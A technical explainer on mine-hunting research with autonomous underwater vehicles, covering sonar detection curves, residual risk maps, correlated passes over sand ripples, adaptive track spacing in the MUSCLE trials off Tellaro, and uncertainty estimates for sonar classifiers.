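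Brothers (2019), in *MCM planning and evaluation for a UxV Toolbox*, notes that this suits ships better than underwater robots, which may need to run tracks in several directions. Brothers's company, Atlas Elektronik UK, instead applies the curve along each track on a two-dimensional grid and combines the results where tracks overlap. Its software can also mark seabed hidden in the shadows of ridges as missed. The centre's 2022 planner also uses a grid and searches for good tracks by generalised annealing, in which the computer tries random changes, keeps those that improve the plan, and sometimes accepts a worse one early on to avoid getting stuck.

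A P(y) curve and a risk map can come from the same model. The centre obtains the curve by averaging P_d over everything except range:

P(y) = Σ P_d(y, z) × P(z)

Here z stands for a combination of image quality and texture, and P(z) is how often that combination occurs. Suppose the ATR finds 80% of mines on sand at 100 metres but only 30% on ripples. If a quarter of the seabed is rippled, the curve's value at 100 metres is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 67.5%. The map keeps the 80% and the 30% separate and shows where each applies.

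Percentage clearance, NATO's traditional measure of a finished hunt, is an average over the whole minefield, so it can hide poorly cleared areas (Hammond, Midtgaard and Connors, 2021, *A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting*). A field cleared to 90% overall could be cleared to 95% over nine tenths of its area and 45% over the rest. A ship whose route ran through the last tenth would face eleven times the risk of one that avoided it.

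Residual risk is the probability of missing a mine if one is there, and does not include the probability that one is there. In *Multi-phase performance evaluation for modern minehunting systems*, Midtgaard, Warakagoda and colleagues combine these two probabilities into the probability that a mine remains in each square, and use this to estimate the danger to a ship on a chosen route.

Even when each square is unlikely to contain a mine, a ship crossing the whole field can be at serious risk. Hammond and colleagues use an example field of 2 square kilometres, divided into 500,000 squares, and assume that it holds at most 128 mines, each with a blast radius of 60 metres. If it held all 128 and the residual risk was 12% everywhere, a square with no contact would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of containing a mine. But about 15 mines would remain in the field, and a ship sailing its full 2-kilometre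 length would pass within the blast radius of nearly two of them on average.

### Combining several passes

When the vehicle covers the same square more than once, the centre's map multiplies the chances of a miss:

residual risk = (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

If the first pass has a 0.7 chance of detecting a mine and the second has a 0.6 chance, the risk of missing it on both is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. This assumes that the passes are independent, meaning that a miss on the first doesn't make a miss on the second more likely. If they were completely dependent, the second pass would find only mines that the first had already found, and the risk would stay at 30%.

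Two passes over sand ripples on the same heading are not independent. The crests cast the same shadows both times, so a mine whose shadow merged with theirs on the first pass will probably be hidden again on the second. Suppose this happens at a quarter of positions, where the ATR has a 10% chance of finding the mine, and that it has a 90% chance everywhere else. The average for one pass is 70%. Multiplying gives a risk of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, after two passes. The correct figure is

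0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.21

So the real risk is 21%, more than twice the estimate. The chance that both passes miss a mine is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between them, which measures how strongly they tend to miss the same mines. Here the covariance is 0.12.

A map that gave every position its own probability would avoid this error, but the centre's 2019 maps used squares 5 metres across. With crests 1.9 metres apart, as in Brest, each square would contain two or three crests, so a single probability per square cannot show whether the mine lies in a good or a bad place between them.

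Changing the heading helps because the crests then hide less of the seabed, or hide different parts of it. If the second pass found 90% of mines wherever they lay, multiplication would correctly give the risk as 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. But some causes of a miss remain on every heading. A mine sunk deep in mud has a short shadow from all sides, so the results of two passes would be partly dependent even at right angles.

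### Changing the spacing between tracks

*Coverage Path Planning with Track Spacing Adaptation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, by Veronika Yordanova and Gips, describes the centre's test of one use of these estimates at sea. In September 2019, MUSCLE surveyed an area of 1,212 by 400 metres off Tellaro, in calm water over a uniform seabed. After each track, it updated its P(y) curve and calculated the maximum range at which its data were still useful. It then chose the track spacing for the rest of the survey.

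MUSCLE's sonar cannot image the seabed within 40 metres of its track on either side, so the vehicle runs its tracks in pairs, each covering the other's blind strip. The two tracks must be at least 80 metres apart so that their blind strips do not overlap, and from each track the sonar must see 40 metres past the other. It therefore needs a range of at least 120 metres. In these tests it recorded nothing beyond 130 metres.

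Within these limits, the software found the fewest tracks that would cover the area. It then chose the closest spacing that did not add another track. This spread the overlap across the survey and placed it at long range, where detection was poor, instead of leaving most of it at the far edge of the area.

Each survey had a matching one with fixed tracks:

| Range assumed at the start | Tracks | Number of tracks | Area with no coverage | Mean risk, covered area | Mean risk, worst part |
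|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 m | Fixed | 7 | 4.4% | 0.654 | 0.841 |
| 145 m | Adaptive | 8 | 0.18% | 0.617 | 0.796 |
| 120 m | Fixed | 8 | 0% | 0.609 | 0.759 |
| 120 m | Adaptive | 8 | under 0.01% | 0.624 | 0.767 |
| 130 m | Fixed | 8 | 0% | 0.622 | 0.811 |
| 130 m | Adaptive | 8 | under 0.01% | 0.606 | 0.769 |

When the assumed range was too long, adapting closed almost all of the gaps but required one extra track, which made the survey 14% longer. When the assumed range was correct, at 130 metres, adapting lowered the risk by 4.2 percentage points in about the worst 30% of the area. The mean risk across the whole area hardly changed, because the closer spacing also lost some of the best data.

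At 120 metres, the fixed and adaptive surveys ran the same tracks, so the difference between their estimates, 0.8 points in the worst part of the area, shows how much the estimates vary by chance. The 4.2-point gain is about five times as large, although one repeated survey is limited evidence for this comparison.

These are estimated risks, not counts of mines found. The same model was used to choose the tracks and to score them, so the scores would not reveal an error in how it relates detection to range. Data also counted as useful at any range where MUSCLE had as little as a 5% chance of detecting a target, a threshold that Yordanova and Gips call arbitrary. An area could therefore have full coverage and still have a residual risk of 95%.

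The centre had worked on adaptive surveys before. The algorithm in *Efficient dense sonar surveys with an autonomous underwater vehicle* changed the vehicle's route during the mission to collect good data everywhere, so the crew would not have to send it out again to fill gaps. Some earlier methods reacted to each track separately, so the vehicle could need extra tracks at the end. The 2019 algorithm avoided this by replanning the whole remaining area each time.

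### Turning the tracks on rippled sand

Running closer tracks on the same heading does little to help where the seabed is rippled. On the 2018 map from Spain, ripples appeared as veins of high risk through safer seabed, and Dugelay and colleagues recommended viewing them again from another angle. They also simulated a vehicle that could change heading during the first survey. It started with tracks that suited the shape of the area, received the recorded risk map one track at a time, and changed heading when it reached the ripples.

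Dugelay and colleagues write that the new tracks followed the ridges and that this would leave fewer shadows. But in the images from Brest, the ripples almost vanished when the track crossed the crests at right angles. In describing the tracks, Dugelay and colleagues may have confused their direction with that of the sound, which runs along the ridges when the track crosses them at right angles. If not, the simulated vehicle turned the wrong way.

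The simulation shows that software can detect ripples and replan a survey from a real risk map. It does not show how many more mines the vehicle would find, because MUSCLE recorded the map on its original tracks and any improvement on the new heading was predicted rather than measured. Yordanova and Gips say that earlier surveys designed to cope with ripples and currents succeeded at sea, but give no detection rates.

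A new heading can also make the survey take longer. In an area 1,212 metres long and 400 metres wide, tracks 100 metres apart would need about four long runs lengthwise or twelve short ones across. The total distance is about the same, but the short runs require eleven turns instead of three. MUSCLE should therefore change heading only where the ripples are bad enough to justify the extra time.

### Classifiers for different seabeds

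The vehicle can change how it interprets the image instead of changing the image itself. Williams and Fakiris tried this before the centre adopted neural networks, in *Exploiting environmental information for improved underwater target classification in sonar imagery* (2014). They trained an ensemble of classifiers, each for a particular kind of seabed. They described the seabed using two measurements from the image, its complexity and its anisotropy, which is how strongly its texture runs in one direction. Ripples have high anisotropy, while a field of scattered rocks is complex but has no main direction.

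Every training example could contribute to every classifier, but it counted for more if its seabed resembled the one the classifier was meant for. Suppose the training data held 100 objects on flat sand and 20 on ripples. Training a classifier for ripples might use a weight of 0.9 for each object on ripples and 0.1 for each object on sand. The ripple examples would then supply 18 of the total weight of 28, or 64%, although they make up only 17% of the objects. Training on the 20 alone would discard any information the other 100 held about the shape of a mine.

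The method also set the number of classifiers from the data. Williams and Fakiris tested it on synthetic aperture sonar images from several large sea experiments between 2008 and 2012, in different places and conditions. They report that it compared favourably with conventional classifiers and with other methods that took the surroundings into account, though the abstract gives no scores. The results also showed which features of an object were most useful on each kind of seabed.

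This approach helps most when a new site resembles some part of the training data. If a vehicle trained in Italy reaches a rippled bay in Norway, it can rely on what it learned from Italian ripples. On a seabed unlike any in the training data, none of the classifiers would be a good match, but the seabed measurements could at least show this, and the vehicle could mark the area for a person to check.

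### A second look with another sonar

The centre has also worked on letting a second vehicle search on its own. *Automatic Target Recognition for Mine Countermeasure Missions using Forward Looking Sonar data* (Palomeras Rovira, Furfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes an ATR system for a sonar that points ahead of the vehicle. Such a sonar shows finer detail than the one on a survey vehicle but covers less ground. The work was part of OCEAN2020, an EU-funded project, and several of the centre's researchers took part.

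One neural network detects possible mines in each sonar frame and another classifies them. The software then adds the results to a grid map of the seabed, which combines detections at nearby positions and filters out false ones. A typical grid map does this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a square starts with a 10% chance of containing a target, and the network responds to 80% of targets and 20% of other objects. One response raises the chance to 31%, a second to 64% and a third to 88%. Each frame without a response undoes one such increase. Objects that keep appearing as the vehicle approaches therefore stand out on the map as brief glints fade.

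When the ATR finds something, the vehicle leaves its search pattern and moves around the object to map it from other sides. Palomeras Rovira and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on recordings from earlier mine-hunting exercises. The abstract gives no detection rates. Ten frames from almost the same angle also provide much less evidence than ten independent looks, which is the same problem as with repeated passes over ripples.

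A risk map could also guide a second vehicle to places where MUSCLE has reported nothing. Yordanova and Gips suggest sending a smaller, more manoeuvrable one to the highest-risk squares while the main survey continues.

The second vehicle could check only a small part of the area. BIONDo's acoustic camera has a 30-degree field of view and a maximum range of 15 metres, so its view is at most about 8 metres wide. At an assumed speed of 1 metre per second, it would cover about 0.03 square kilometres an hour, roughly a thirtieth of what MUSCLE can scan. These visits would be worthwhile only if the risk map correctly identified the worst few per cent of the seabed.

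### When the risk estimate is wrong

The surveys off Tellaro gave reason to doubt the map itself. The seabed there was uniform and free of obvious difficulties, yet the mean residual risk was between 0.61 and 0.65. Taken literally, this means that MUSCLE would have missed about six mines in ten on an easy seabed a few kilometres from the centre. Yordanova and Gips thought it more likely that the model behind the map was "suboptimally trained". If a model can be wrong this close to the centre, it could be more wrong in a distant sea.

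An estimate that is too high wastes time on unnecessary passes, but one that is too low is more dangerous because ships may then sail through an area that the vehicle has searched badly. The method does not ensure that its errors will be overestimates.

Hammond and colleagues explain that the relation between a sonar image and the chance of finding a mine in it is too complicated to derive directly, so most methods measure a few properties of small image windows and use a learned rule to convert them into probabilities. That rule can fail in the same ways as a classifier. The model has to extrapolate if the new seabed has unfamiliar textures, and it cannot detect the problem if the textures are familiar but mines behave differently there. For example, firm mud and soft mud might look alike in an image, but a mine would sink further into the soft mud. A model trained on firm mud would then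 underestimate the risk in soft mud with great confidence.

The uncertainty estimate is meant to deal with unfamiliar textures. In *Classification of Imaging Artifacts in Synthetic Aperture Sonar With Bayesian Deep Learning* (2025), Orescanin, Olson and colleagues tested how well such estimates identify a network's mistakes. Their network assessed image quality rather than detecting mines. It classified images as clean or as degraded by noise, an incorrect speed of sound or an error in the vehicle's heading. A risk map could use these classifications, since image quality is one of its inputs.

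The researchers took sharp images from a Norwegian HUGIN vehicle and introduced the faults during processing, so they knew the right answer for each patch. In an ordinary network every weight is a single number. Here each weight was a bell curve, and the network classified a patch many times with weights drawn from those curves. The researchers averaged the resulting probabilities p for the C = 4 possible answers and measured the uncertainty by their entropy:

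H = −(Σ p log p) / log C

H is 1 when all four answers are equally likely and 0.5 when two are equally likely and the others are ruled out. If one answer has a probability of 97% and the rest have 1% each, H is about 0.12.

The network's F1 score rose from 0.92 to 0.98 when the researchers discarded the 20% of patches with the highest uncertainty. The four classes were equally common, so these scores are close to the share of correct answers. Out of 100 patches, the network would get about 8 wrong, and discarding the 20 most uncertain would remove six or seven of those errors, along with about 13 correct answers. A mine hunter cannot ignore a fifth of the seabed, but it could rank patches by uncertainty to choose where to look again.

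However, the gain from 0.92 to 0.98 was not measured on unfamiliar seabeds. The test patches came from the same 25 images as the training patches, though from separate parts of them. Orescanin and colleagues also kept three whole images out of training, and these give a better idea of what happens in a new place:

- The first showed rock and a channel of mud, with textures similar to some in the training data. The network did well on the rock. It made more mistakes in the mud, where its uncertainty was also higher.
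- The second showed sand with marks from fishing trawls, which the training images did not contain. The network recognised most of the faults, but it wrongly classified the undamaged version of the image as having a heading error. Its uncertainty was high there.
- The third showed ripples, and real waves and currents had already spoiled it. Nobody knew the right answer for each patch, so the researchers could not score it.

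The second image is encouraging because the network was uncertain where it was wrong. But it is only one image, and the researchers did not report how much discarding uncertain patches would have improved its score. The network also struggled when an image had several faults at once, as images from a rough sea often do. When noise was strong, the network could not detect the other faults at all.

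Image quality was hardest to judge on plain sand, although it is one of the easiest backgrounds for finding a mine. Blurring visibly changes an image of a rock but barely changes one of featureless sand. Geilhufe (2019) encountered this problem with a method that measures sharpness from small bright points in the image. Where the method finds no such points, it relies on the vehicle's records of its own motion and surroundings. A vehicle might therefore assign high uncertainty to good images of easy seabed and waste time going back to those areas.

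This kind of uncertainty estimate cannot solve the problem of the soft mud. All the sampled versions of the network learn from the same data, so they may give the same wrong answer when the image looks familiar.

An older method from La Spezia needs no reference data from a similar seabed. In *Combining model based and in situ performance prediction to evaluate detection*, Gazagnaire, Beaujean and Stack describe how the centre inserted artificial targets into real side-scan images from the area being searched. Running the ATR on these images shows how many of the targets it finds among the local rocks and ripples. The method takes a lot of computation, which is a disadvantage aboard a vehicle. The result also depends on how realistic the inserted targets are, and an engineer who did not know that the mud was soft would insert mines that sat too high on it.

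Laying a few dummy mines at the site would test all of these estimates together. Off Tellaro, a mean risk of 0.61 implied that the ATR would find about 8 of 20 dummies. If it had found 14 or more, the map would almost certainly have been too pessimistic, because an accurate map would give that result less than 1% of the time. The dummies would also sink into soft mud as real mines of the same size and weight do, an effect that neither the uncertainty estimate nor the inserted targets can reproduce. A navy can lay dummies in its own waters in peacetime, but this is much harder in a channel where an enemy has already laid mines.
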